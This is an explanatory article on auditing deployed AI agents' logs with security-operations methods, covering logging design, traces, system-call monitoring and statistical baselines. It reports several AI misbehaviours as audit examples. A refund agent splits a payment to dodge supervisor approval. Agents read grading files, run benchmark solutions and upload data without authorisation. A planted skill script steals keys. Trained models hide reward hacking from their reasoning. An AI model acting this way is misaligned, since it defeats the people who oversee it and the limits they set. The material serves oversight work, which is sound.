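# Auditing AI behaviour logs with the exploratory methods of security operations centres

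## Security log analysis and the records AI systems leave

Auditing AI behaviour logs means examining a deployed AI system's records to establish what the system did and whether the people responsible for it should accept that. This work grew with the arrival of agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a command line, a browser or a company database. An agent may take anywhere from a few steps to several thousand, and each one adds to a record that somebody may later have to account for.

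Auditors of AI systems can borrow from the older practice of security log analysis. When NIST, the US standards institute, first issued guidance on security logs in 2006, many organisations were only starting to think about the subject, according to the draft revision of that guidance, *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023). Security teams have since developed routines for finding a few harmful events among a great many harmless ones, and AI auditors face much the same problem.

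### Alerts and hunts

Scarfone and Souppaya define a log as a record of events in an organisation's computing assets. Each entry describes one event, which can be anything observable, such as a user logging in, a program opening a file or a server refusing a connection. Logs help catch attackers, but Scarfone and Souppaya also list auditing, establishing baselines (descriptions of normal activity) and verifying that systems operate as intended, which is close to what an AI auditor wants.

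The people who read these logs for signs of attack form a security operations centre, or SOC. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes it as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. At a small college the SOC may be one administrator's extra duty, while a large company or a government staffs a whole centre. Nearly all SOCs have more data than they can handle. A typical one takes in tens or hundreds of millions of events a day, according to a passage from MITRE's older handbook reprinted by the security site GBHackers. The figure is dated, but nobody can read logs of roughly that size from top to bottom.

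A SOC relies on a SIEM (security information and event management) system, a central store where it collects, searches and correlates logs. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, explains how this works. The SIEM gathers log entries from many sources and raises an alert when they depart from a baseline or match a rule. A simple rule might trigger when an account fails to log in ten times within a minute and then succeeds. Analysts can also write their own queries and run them on a schedule or when they suspect a problem.

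When detection rules are too lax, real attacks pass without an alert, and a team that has come to depend on alerts will not go looking for them. Rules that are too sensitive produce so many false alarms that analysts miss the real ones or reach them late, a problem known as alert fatigue. The agencies find overly sensitive rules more common, because security teams prefer to collect too much.

Responding to alerts therefore covers only what the rule writers foresaw. Threat hunting covers some of the rest. Bianco's *Introducing the PEAK Threat Hunting Framework* defines it as any process, manual or machine-assisted, for finding incidents that an organisation's automatic detection has missed. MITRE recommends it to SOCs whose response to ordinary incidents is already mature. It is most clearly needed against attackers who use only the legitimate tools already on a machine, a practice known as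 "living off the land". Each action looks like something an administrator might do, so only the combination of actions, or a departure from the organisation's habits, reveals the attacker.

An AI agent that misbehaves is often in the same position. It can do all its damage with tools its operator gave it.

### Exploration and confirmation

A hunter often starts without a definite question, and statisticians have studied how to do that well. John Tukey named this approach exploratory data analysis (EDA) and gave it its best-known form in his 1977 book of that title. The analyst first looks at the data through counts, summaries and plots, then forms hypotheses from what turns up, and only afterwards tests them. Friendly (2022), in *Rememberances of Things EDA*, quotes the opening of the book's first chapter, where Tukey calls the activity "detective work". SAS's *Exploratory and Confirmatory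 Data Analysis* extends the comparison by likening confirmation to a court trial, which evaluates the evidence the detective gathered.

Tukey saw exploration as more than a preliminary step. In *We need both exploratory and confirmatory* (1980), he held that finding the question is often more important than finding the answer. In his 1993 lectures, *Exploratory Data Analysis: Past, Present, and Future*, he said that truly confirmatory work requires data collected, or at least extracted, after the analyst has clearly formulated the question. Exploration can be looser, and Tukey accepted that it will turn up some chance patterns along with lasting ones.

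A small calculation shows why he wanted the separation. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to settle refund requests, and an auditor compares the agent's runs in twenty ways, such as by weekday, language and product type. If none of the differences is real and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the auditor then tests that difference on the same runs, the test will "confirm" it, because the pattern came from those runs. A test on the following week's runs would probably not find it.

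Andrew Gelman rejects the division between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. In *Exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing* (2025), he treats both as ways of checking a model. He objects when analysts plot the raw data, run the main analysis and stop there, because plotting the data against the fitted model would help them judge whether to trust it. This is a good reason to keep exploring after a test, but it doesn't justify testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it.

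Security practice has adopted Tukey's idea by name. Bianco sorts hunts into three kinds. Hypothesis-driven hunts start from a supposition about an attacker. Baseline hunts, which he also labels "Exploratory Data Analysis or EDA", establish what is normal and search for deviations. Model-assisted hunts use machine learning to model normal or malicious behaviour. Hunters have mostly not needed a separate confirmation step, because finding one of an intruder's programs on a server is enough to confirm a suspected intrusion.

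Some AI audits work like that too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. Such events are rare and easy to verify by hand, so the analyst may only need to confirm a few cases, and the main worry is missing one. Claims about how often something happens, or what causes it, need stronger evidence. Tukey's rule applies in full to these claims, but it is easy to follow in a live deployment because new runs arrive every day.

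The opposite mistake is to skip exploring the data. Peter Huber, one of the statisticians whose recollections Friendly collected, fears that data scientists now face data sets too massive to explore and leave them to "blind batch processing". In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) see the same temptation with AI logs and want researchers to read some of the records before building any scanner, their word for an automatic check that looks for a pattern across many records. They add, as Tukey would have, that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence.

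### A login log beside an agent's transcript

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a transcript is the ordered record of that run. A transcript contains the instructions, the language model's messages, its written reasoning if the provider makes it available, and the tool calls. A tool call is a single action the agent requests, together with its arguments and result.

An ordinary login log starts out as lines of text like this one:

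`Mar 12 09:14:02 web01 sshd[2211]: Failed password for mlopez from 198.51.100.7 port 50122 ssh2`

Software splits the line into fields. The table shows three such entries beside a run by the imaginary shop's refund agent, using the same fields for both.

| Record | Time | Actor | Action | Object | Result | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 09:14:02 | mlopez | log in | server web01 | failed | |
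| Login | 09:14:09 | mlopez | log in | server web01 | succeeded | |
| Login | 09:31:27 | mlopez | log out | server web01 | succeeded | |
| Agent | 10:02:11 | shop | instruct | refund agent | received | "Settle refund requests. A customer's refund above €100 needs a supervisor's approval." |
| Agent | 10:02:12 | customer | request | order 5512 | received | "The coffee machine came with a cracked tank. I'd like my €140 back." |
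| Agent | 10:02:15 | refund agent | call `get_order` | order 5512 | €140, delivered | |
| Agent | 10:02:20 | refund agent | call `issue_refund` | order 5512, €70 | succeeded | Reasoning: "The claim looks valid but is over the limit. Two refunds of €70 would each go through." |
| Agent | 10:02:22 | refund agent | call `issue_refund` | order 5512, €70 | succeeded | |
| Agent | 10:02:26 | refund agent | send message | customer | delivered | "Your €140 is on its way." |

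Entries in security logs and AI agent logs both record a time, an actor, an action, an object and a result. An auditor can therefore analyse an agent's tool calls the way a SOC analyses security events, by counting, sorting and filtering them and joining them to other logs. For example, an auditor could easily find every order that received two refunds within a minute.

The records differ in the last column. The login log doesn't record what mlopez was supposed to be doing on the server, so an analyst has to ask somebody. The transcript contains both the shop's €100 rule and, a few rows away, the breach. It also includes the agent's reasoning, from which the auditor can see that the agent split the sum into two €70 refunds to stay under the limit. Without that reasoning, the refunds could be a double click or a payment for two damaged parts. Kirgis and colleagues consider written reasoning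 especially valuable because it often reveals intent before any action does.

The same column is also the hardest to search. Another run might contain the same manoeuvre with the words "process it in instalments", or with no reasoning at all, and a query for "over the limit" would find neither. The instruction row may also be incomplete. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions come from the task, the scaffold (the software that wraps the model and gives it tools) and the model's provider, which can make it difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. If the shop's log had left out its own rule, nobody could judge the two refunds from the transcript.

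Security logs, like AI logs, can be messy. The Australian agencies count parsing unstructured logs among the standing difficulties of a SIEM, along with sources that use different names for the same field.

### What the auditor asks

In the refund run, the customer wanted €140 and got it, so a check that compared only the request with the outcome would mark the run a success. Kirgis and colleagues object to outcome-only scoring because two runs can end identically even when one of them took steps that nobody would have approved.

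The auditor then has to ask whether the means were acceptable. Here they were not, because the agent set the amounts so that no supervisor would see them. This is a separate question from whether the agent stayed within its permissions. The payment system applied its limit to each refund separately and accepted both, so an auditor who reviewed only permissions would find nothing wrong. Auditors who assume that the instructions allow whatever the software allows will miss cases like this.

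The last question is how often the agent splits refunds. One split refund is a fault to repair. If the agent splits one in ten of the refunds that should go to a supervisor, the shop's limit has a serious gap, and somebody has to work out how much money went through it. The prevalence of the behaviour is the share of runs in which it actually occurs, and a single transcript is not enough to measure it.

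Kirgis and colleagues argue that deployers, the organisations that put an agent to work, are best placed to decide what is unacceptable, because their industry, customers and regulators determine which runs are failures. A bank and a games shop, for example, might disagree about whether the same transcript shows a failure.

### Evaluations and deployments

Most published work on AI logs concerns evaluations, in which researchers set an agent fixed tasks in a test environment and score the results. Kirgis and colleagues define log analysis as taking place during a benchmark evaluation, which uses a standard set of tasks with known solutions. Dubois and colleagues also include conversations between chatbots and users, but their worked example is again an evaluation. They ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges, ten times each, and read the logs to check whether the scores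 were trustworthy.

Auditors of a deployed system have no score to defend, but they also can't use one to choose which transcripts to read. Dubois and colleagues advise analysts to sample transcripts from both passes and failures, and to look at tasks where repeated attempts came out differently. The refund agent's runs aren't marked pass or fail, and each customer's request arrives only once, so there are no repeated attempts to compare. The auditor must rely on substitutes such as complaints, reversed payments or a supervisor's later decision, all of which are incomplete. The records also contain real people's names and purchases, so privacy limits who may read them.

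Auditing deployment logs avoids two problems with evaluations: models can detect that they are being tested, and the tasks can be flawed. Dubois and colleagues report that error messages in a test called AgentHarm exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in an evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. After they removed those tasks, the average rate at which 13 models solved a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

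Their next result is directly relevant to the refund agent. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for an exception to the policy. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, scored roughly the same on the benchmark, yet GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but they are enough to show that a benchmark score can miss behaviour a shop would care about. A shop can learn how hard its real customers push only from its own logs.

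### The order of work

An audit modelled on security work begins with collecting the records and making them searchable, because an instruction or tool result that nobody stored is lost. The auditor next learns what normal activity looks like, and can then test specific suspicions with queries. Queries work on fields, so scanners have to turn the written text into labels that an auditor can count. These steps find only behaviour that somebody thought to look for, so the auditor needs other methods to find behaviour nobody imagined. Both kinds of search produce more candidates than people have time to read, so the auditor has to choose which cases people review. AI assistants can now carry out much of the investigation, but it makes sense to bring them in last, when the auditor knows each step well enough to notice a bad answer.

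## Collecting AI activity records and making them searchable

Security teams can often work around a missing log, because an attacker who reached a server may also have left entries in the firewall's log. But an AI agent's instructions and the file contents it read before a decision may exist nowhere outside the run, so someone has to set up a way to store them before the run begins.

Suppose a software company gives its developers a coding agent that fixes bugs, writes tests and updates old code. The agent works through a command line, with the permissions of the developer who started it. Over 30 days it completes 40,000 runs, with an average of 30 tool calls and 60,000 tokens of text per run. A token is the unit of text that language models read and write, and averages about four characters of English. The company wants to know whether the agent does anything its developers wouldn't accept.

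### Where, what and how to log

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies and divides the design of a logging system into three choices: where, what and how to log.

A system can log whole runs, individual calls to models and tools, or the messages that pass between agents and other components. The coding company needs run and call records from the start. Message records become important once its agent hands work to another agent, such as a code reviewer. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods cover an agent's local activity well but handoffs less consistently. Logs from both agents don't help much unless at least one shows which request led to which reply.

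On what to log, the survey distinguishes five kinds of information. The examples in the table come from the imaginary coding company.

| Information | Example | A question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | agent version, repository, developer | Did the behaviour start with an update? |
| Inputs and results | a test command and its output | What had the agent seen before it edited the test? |
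| Runtime data | times, token counts, cost | Which runs took unusually long? |
| Reasoning | "The test looks wrong, so I'll remove it." | Did the agent believe the test was faulty? |
| Permissions | write access to one repository | Could the agent legitimately change that file? |

Fewer methods record an agent's reasoning and permissions than record other details of its activity. Software can observe a command and its output directly, but the agent has to expose its reasoning, and someone has to attach the permissions to each action.

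A company can build logging into the agent's scaffold or intercept activity from outside, for example at a network gateway or in the operating system. Built-in logging has access to the agent's context but misses activity outside the scaffold. External logging captures that activity, but someone then has to work out which run caused it. Only a few of the systems in the survey combine the two.

Wang and colleagues conclude that detailed logs may not contain enough evidence, and that whether they do depends on the question rather than on the size of the log. For example, the auditor might ask in June whether the coding agent had permission to change a deployment file in May. The company could have every command and output from all 40,000 runs and still be unable to answer if nobody stored the permissions that applied in May.

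Later processing can't reliably fill such a gap. The survey describes Watson, a tool that reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but an auditor should label the result as an inference. Wang and colleagues want researchers to test which records matter by withholding one type at a time and seeing which analyses fail. Before launch, a company can run a simpler test by writing down the questions it expects to face, staging a few runs in which the agent misbehaves in known ways, and trying to answer the questions from the logs alone.

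### From a transcript to linked tables

A scaffold typically saves each transcript as one long file, which makes a single run easy to read but thousands of runs hard to compare. A small loading program can split the files into three tables that share a run number. Here is part of one run.

**Runs**

| Run | Started | Agent version | Repository | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20417 | 3 June, 10:02 | 2.3 | billing | completed |

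**Messages**

| Run | Step | Author | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20417 | 1 | developer | "The date test fails. Please fix it." |
| 20417 | 2 | agent | "I'll run the test first." |
| 20417 | 4 | agent | "A package is missing. The setup script should install it." |

**Tool calls**

| Run | Step | Tool | Arguments | Result | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20417 | 3 | shell | `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | "No module named tzdata" | 1 |
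| 20417 | 5 | shell | `bash scripts/setup_env.sh` | "Done." | 0 |

The run number lets the auditor combine the tables in any query language, for example to find the repositories where version 2.3 runs setup scripts most often. The step number preserves the order of events across messages and tool calls. Auditors need this order to tell whether an agent edited a test before or after seeing it fail, since editing it afterwards is more suspicious.

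The same value in a column can mean different things. In the table above, an exit code of 1 means that the test run failed. The search program `grep` also returns 1 when it finds no match, so a count of "failed" commands would mix real failures with searches that found nothing. The problem grows when a company uses several agents. Wang and colleagues warn that records from different systems can share a format and still differ in meaning. A data dictionary, which documents what each column means, prevents some of these mistakes.

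It also helps to keep the original records. FOAP, one system in the survey, uses a language model to convert varied records into a common form while the agent is still running, and stores the raw events alongside the converted ones. In its evaluation, conversion succeeded less often when the events were more varied. Without the raw events, a company could not repair the failed conversions.

### What traces standardise

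Companies can take their column names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared names for records of software activity. In OpenTelemetry, a trace covers one request from start to finish. It consists of spans, each of which records one unit of work, such as a call to a model, with its start time, end time and identifier.

*Transcripts and AI Observability*, documentation from the data-streaming company Redpanda, describes how a customer-support agent looks up an order. The agent calls a language model to decide what to do, calls the `get_order_status` tool, and then calls the model again with the result. The tool runs as a separate service and produces its own spans. Each of these has the same trace identifier as the agent's spans and includes the identifier of its parent span, so an auditor can rebuild the sequence without guessing from timestamps. When the customer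 writes again, a new trace begins, and a conversation identifier links it to the old one.

The spans map easily onto the three tables. An `invoke_agent` span supplies the row for a run, `chat` spans supply the messages, and `execute_tool` spans supply the tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's name and version, the model, the conversation and the number of tokens.

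By default, however, the spans leave out the text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells makers of logging software not to capture instructions, messages and outputs unless the user opts in. Tool arguments and results are optional too. This default is reasonable because the content is bulky and often sensitive. But it means the coding company would learn that its agent used the shell 30 times in a run and how long each command took, but not what the commands were.

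Coding assistants also differ in what they export. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, VS Code Copilot exports traces, metrics and events, and has a separate setting for capturing content. OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, while Claude Code exports both and has traces in beta. If developers at one company use all three, the auditor will have a different set of records for each.

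OpenTelemetry lists eight fields for a tool call, from the tool's name to its result. Even with every option switched on, none of them describes what the agent had permission to do, so the company has to add that itself.

Sampling is another setting to check. An auditor looking for rare events needs more than the small share of traces that is often enough for engineers looking for slow servers. Suppose four of the 40,000 runs delete something they shouldn't. If the company keeps a random 1% of traces, it has a 0.99⁴, or about 96%, chance of losing all four. Redpanda advertises that it keeps every trace for this kind of use.

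The field names may still change. OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and its *Moved* now directs readers there. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the conventions were marked "Development" in the new repository, which had no official release as of 21 August. Until the conventions are stable, storing their version with each record is worthwhile, because a renamed field can otherwise look like a behaviour that suddenly stopped.

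### How much there is to read

People often assume that AI logs are larger and less structured than security logs. The coding company's figures make it possible to test the assumption about size.

- Tool calls: 40,000 runs × 30 = 1.2 million.
- Text: 40,000 runs × 60,000 tokens = 2.4 billion tokens. At four characters each, this is 9.6 billion characters, or about 10 GB.
- Reading one run: 60,000 tokens are about 45,000 English words. At 250 words a minute they take 180 minutes, or 3 hours.
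- Reading every run: 40,000 × 3 = 120,000 hours. If a full-time employee works 160 hours a month, the company would need 750 people who did nothing else.

A month of text therefore fits on a cheap memory stick, but the company could never read it all. The three-hour figure is rough, since people skim repetitive output faster than prose and read unfamiliar code more slowly. Even if it is ten times too high, reading the text would still take 75 people working full time.

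Saving the complete input of every model call can make a log much bigger than it needs to be. A language model has no memory between calls, so the scaffold normally sends it the whole conversation each time. If a run grows by 2,000 tokens at each of 30 steps, the model receives 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on up to 60,000, for a total of 930,000. The log will then hold about 15 times as much text as the run contains, or roughly 150 GB for the month. A messages table avoids this because it stores each message once.

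Security logs were already larger than the coding agent's text in 2010, when Bitincka, Ganapathi and colleagues described the log-search system Splunk in *Optimizing Data Analysis with a Semi-structured Time Series Database*. One Splunk customer, a university with about 600 devices, indexed 40 GB of logs a day. That is 1,200 GB a month, or 120 times the coding agent's text. They also mention that services such as Google and Facebook produced billions of web-server records daily. At an assumed 300 bytes each, four billion records a day come to 1.2 terabytes.

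The university didn't need anyone to read its 40 GB because most of what matters about a login fits into a few fields. A security analyst can count failed logins by address without looking at individual lines. But whether a coding agent had a good reason to remove a test may depend on a paragraph of reasoning, the developer's request and the code itself. The coding company is therefore limited by how much people can read, and storage hardly matters.

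Some organisations, above all AI developers, do have very large volumes of records. A developer whose service handled 100 million conversations a day, at a modest 4,000 tokens each, would add 1.6 terabytes of text daily. Companies such as OpenAI, which also monitors its own agents internally, have to plan how to store and search their records as well as how to read them.

Bitincka and colleagues built Splunk for machine-generated logs, most of which they describe as unstructured text files whose format varies between systems and changes without warning. They argue that designing a fixed table in advance didn't work well, partly because messages nobody has seen before tend to appear when new problems occur. Splunk therefore stores the text with a few basic fields, such as the time and the source, and extracts other fields only when somebody searches.

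One of their examples is a search for entries from June 2010 whose `group` field has the value "pipeline". Splunk first uses its index of times and keywords to fetch every entry from that month that contains the word. It then splits these entries into fields and discards the one in which "pipeline" appears outside the `group` field. The same two steps would find every run in which the coding agent called `setup_env.sh`.

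AI records are in one respect more structured than the logs Splunk handled, because a trace identifier links an agent's model calls and tool calls exactly. Bitincka and colleagues noted that different logs rarely shared an identifier, so analysts usually had to match events by time. The main difference is that the meaning of the text matters in AI records, and a keyword index can't capture it.

### Records that don't depend on the agent

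Most of the records so far come from the agent's own software. The model writes the messages and reasoning, and the scaffold records which tool the model called and what it returned. These records don't show what happens inside a tool call. In run 20417, the agent started `setup_env.sh`, and the transcript contains only that command and the word "Done." The script may have installed a package or copied the company's source code to an outside server.

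*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) records this activity from outside the agent. It starts the agent in a small virtual machine with its own operating system. Monitoring begins after setup and stops before the results are copied out, so that installing the agent doesn't count as its behaviour. Linux's audit system records the system calls made by the agent and every program it starts. These calls are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Another tool, Zeek, records network traffic. To keep the log manageable, AgentSpy omits very frequent calls that don't name a file, program or host.

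Bühler and colleagues illustrate the difference between transcripts and system calls with an agent that checks a bibliography for invented references. The agent uses a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts for the task, to which an attacker has added a script that uploads the user's private keys and then performs the expected check. The transcript shows one successful tool call, while the system calls show a program opening the private key file and connecting to an unknown host. A single step can also involve a lot of activity without an attacker. In one ordinary run, a short piece of code connected to the reference database Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles.

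AgentSpy reduces each run to the commands it ran, the files it read or wrote and the hosts it contacted, with a count for each. It can then measure how alike two runs are. For each type of resource it converts the counts into proportions and calculates

similarity(a, b) = Σ min(pₐ, p_b) / Σ max(pₐ, p_b),

where pₐ and p_b are a resource's proportions in runs a and b, and the sums cover every resource of that type. If one run contacts Crossref ten times and another database twice, and a second run contacts them 20 and 4 times, the proportions match and the similarity is 1. If the second run divides its contacts equally, the similarity falls to (1/2 + 1/6) / (5/6 + 1/2), or 0.5. AgentSpy averages the results for commands, files and hosts.

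The test of this measure covered 77 tasks, with three models and three runs per task. In 92.2% of comparisons, sets of runs from the same task were more alike than sets that included a very different task. This shows that the summaries contain information about behaviour, although telling unrelated tasks apart is a fairly easy test.

In the next experiment, which is closer to an audit, two members of Bühler and colleagues' team independently inspected AgentSpy's reports on the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test. They found activity unrelated to the task in 16 combinations (18%), including six (7%) in which the agent had read the files used for grading. In 15 of the 88 (17%), the agent had reached its result without the guidance in the skill, and in two of these it had run the benchmark's own solution. The inspectors disagreed on only two combinations,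 but their idea of "unrelated" was strict and included a DuckDuckGo web search made while checking references, which many users would accept.

For security, AgentSpy applies fixed rules to system calls, such as an alert whenever a program opens a private key. The researchers planted one malicious script from each of five attack categories and ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those attacks. The four it missed all used the backdoor script, which added a malicious address to a project's settings. No rule covered such a change inside the folder where the agent was free to work.

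AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without an attack, but with so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 9% at the 95% confidence level. Across the coding company's 40,000 runs, that rate would mean about 3,600 false alarms. Bühler and colleagues also found no significant slowdown from monitoring, but with ten runs per condition, their comparison could detect only large effects.

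The coding company could collect such records without adopting AgentSpy, since Linux's audit system and Zeek are ordinary security tools that its SOC may already use. Telling the agent's actions apart from the developer's is harder, because the agent works under the developer's account and the operating system lists both under the same name. Giving the agent its own account or virtual machine is an easy fix if it is done before the audit. The logs should also go straight to a store that the agent can't write to, because an agent with a command line may be able to alter files on its own machine.

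Adding system records would enlarge the archive. If every tool call left 500 entries of 300 bytes each, the month would produce 600 million entries, or 180 GB. That is only 6 GB a day, and the entries have regular fields that software can count.

A list of contacted hosts can be useful even when nobody suspects an attack. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. An agent had retrieved the right data but then uploaded it to a public text-sharing site without authorisation, to get a web address it could cite. A reviewer who checked the list for unfamiliar hosts could have noticed the site without reading the transcript.

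### When the reasoning leaves things out

System calls show what a program did, but an auditor still needs the agent's written reasoning to judge why. Bühler and colleagues point out that some model providers return this reasoning only in encrypted form. Even when the text is available, training can make it less informative.

In October 2026 Google reported a case of this. Developers often train models by rewarding good results, and a model may learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a shortcut, such as making a test pass without solving the problem. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training also acts on the model's written reasoning.

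Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

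An auditor who only counted suspicious phrases would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was probably getting worse. Suppose the coding agent takes a shortcut in 1% of its runs, or 400 a month. The reasoning would not mention the shortcut in 45 of those runs at the earlier rate, and in 146 at the later rate. Even a perfect search of the reasoning would miss these runs.

These figures come from one small run that was not part of any production model, so they are not enough to estimate how often the coding company's agent keeps quiet about misbehaviour. They still show that an absence of confessions is poor evidence of good behaviour. Auditors can rarely check how a provider trained its model, so they should compare the agent's reasoning with its commands and the files it changed wherever they can.

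### Privacy, access and retention

A coding agent's transcripts can contain passwords, customer records from a test database and a developer's complaints about a colleague, so a leak would do more harm if the log is more complete.

OpenTelemetry gives developers three ways to handle content. They can record none, which is the default. They can store it in the trace itself, which suits test environments and cases where the storage meets privacy rules. For production systems with sensitive or bulky data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a reference to it in the trace. The trace and the content can then have different access rules. At the coding company, analysts could count tool calls and compare agent versions without opening any messages, and a smaller group could read the full text of selected runs.

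Tool arguments need the same protection as messages, because a password typed into a command ends up in the tool calls table. Redpanda warns that transcripts may contain sensitive information from tool inputs and outputs, and advises restricting access to the transcripts. The company could remove recognisable secrets before storage and replace developers' names with codes. It should always use the same code for the same developer, so that the auditor can still see when one developer's runs account for most of a problem.

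Six months of transcripts take up about 60 GB, so storage costs give the company little reason to delete anything. The limits on retention are mainly legal. EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, but the EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

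As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so companies need to check the amended text for their deadline. A coding agent doesn't count as high-risk just because it writes code. It is still reasonable to keep its tool calls and run details for at least six months, because an auditor who discovers a problem in June will want to know when it began. The company can delete most of the full text sooner if it first saves any runs still needed for an investigation.

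## Finding out what normal activity looks like

The coding company now has a month of runs in three linked tables, but nobody there can yet tell an odd run from an ordinary one. Security teams have the same problem when they start collecting a new kind of log or take over the network of a company they have bought. They can then use a baseline hunt, the exploratory type of hunt in Bianco's PEAK framework. Splunk's *Baseline Hunting with the PEAK Framework* explains how an analyst chooses and researches a data source, describes its fields, summarises their values, investigates whatever stands out, and writes up the result so that later searches can start from it.

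Most of this works on an agent's records with little change. It works less well on free text and on agents whose behaviour changes suddenly after an update.

### Choosing and describing the records

Splunk advises starting with the source that matters most, then consulting the vendor's documentation, any existing alerts and the people who run the system. The coding company would naturally start with the tool calls table, because the agent changes files and contacts other machines through tool calls. The team that maintains the agent can supply the agent's instructions, its list of tools, any limits on run length and the dates of updates.

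The next step is to divide the records into similar groups. Splunk's example is to separate user desktops from application servers, which behave differently. Agent activity also varies by task. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The agent worked for an average of 6.3 minutes before replying when a developer asked it to write or restructure code, and 3.5 minutes when asked to explain or test code. A single baseline would make ordinary code-writing tasks look slow and hide explanations that took unusually long, so the coding company should set separate baselines for bug fixes, new tests and updates to old code.

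Splunk recommends 30 to 90 days of data for most sources. Splunk's *The PEAK Threat Hunting Framework* adds that slow activity, such as an attacker who tries only a few passwords a day, may need a longer window.

The analyst then writes the data dictionary, which gives the name, data type and a short description of each important field, and explains what its values mean. Here is part of a data dictionary for the coding agent.

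| Field | Type | How to read it | Summary for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | category | `shell` covers hundreds of different programs | most common values, number of distinct values |
| Exit code | category | the meaning depends on the program | share of each value, by program |
| Duration | number | may include time spent waiting for a developer's approval | median and high percentiles |
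| Ended | category | "completed" means that the agent stopped, not that it succeeded | share of each value |
| Message | free text | written by the model | length only |

The data type determines which summary makes sense. Averaging exit codes, for example, is meaningless, even though they look like numbers. Durations can also mislead if they are measured differently. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. Codex reported how long each tool ran, but for Claude Code the researchers had to subtract one timestamp from another. A company that put both sets of durations in one column would be comparing different measurements.

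### Why run lengths mislead

The coding agent makes an average of 30 tool calls per run. Suppose the standard deviation, which measures how widely runs spread around that average, is 12. A z-score expresses how far a value lies from the mean in standard deviations:

z = (value − mean) / standard deviation.

Splunk gives two or three standard deviations as the usual threshold for an outlier. With a mean of 30 calls and a standard deviation of 12, three standard deviations above the mean is 66 calls. If run lengths followed a normal curve, about 0.135% of runs would exceed this, or 54 of the 40,000, which is few enough for an auditor to look at.

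Run lengths rarely follow a normal curve, because a run can't have fewer than zero calls but an agent that keeps failing a test and retrying can make thousands. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median session had 25 tool calls and the mean was 101, because 1% of sessions had more than 1,438. Cost was even more skewed, with a median of $0.61 per session and a mean of $9.70.

Even much milder skew makes the rule unreliable. Suppose the coding agent's run lengths have the same mean and standard deviation as before, but their logarithms follow a normal curve. About 500 runs, instead of 54, would then exceed 66 calls, and most of them would be ordinary long runs. The lower threshold is 30 − 36, or −6 calls, so the rule could never flag a run that finished suspiciously fast.

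A few extreme runs can also hide less extreme ones. If ten runs got stuck in a loop and made 5,000 calls each, the standard deviation would rise from 12 to about 79, and the threshold from 66 to about 270. A run with 200 calls would then go unnoticed.

Calculating z-scores on the logarithms of the run lengths corrects for the skew. In the example, the thresholds would be about 9 and 88 calls, with roughly 54 runs below the first and 54 above the second.

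To limit the influence of extreme runs, the auditor can use the median instead of the mean and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the standard deviation. If seven runs in a rarely used repository made 18, 22, 25, 28, 31, 40 and 400 calls, the median would be 28 and the MAD would be 6, while the mean would be about 81.

1. The median is 28.
2. The distances from the median are 10, 6, 3, 0, 3, 12 and 372.
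3. The median of these distances, the MAD, is 6.
4. Multiplying the MAD by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation on normal data, and gives 8.9.
5. The longest run is therefore (400 − 28) / 8.9, or about 42 units from the median.

The ordinary z-score of the same run is only 2.3, because the run itself has pushed up both the mean and the standard deviation. With ten or fewer values, no ordinary z-score can reach 3, however extreme the value. This limit matters once an auditor has divided the runs into small groups.

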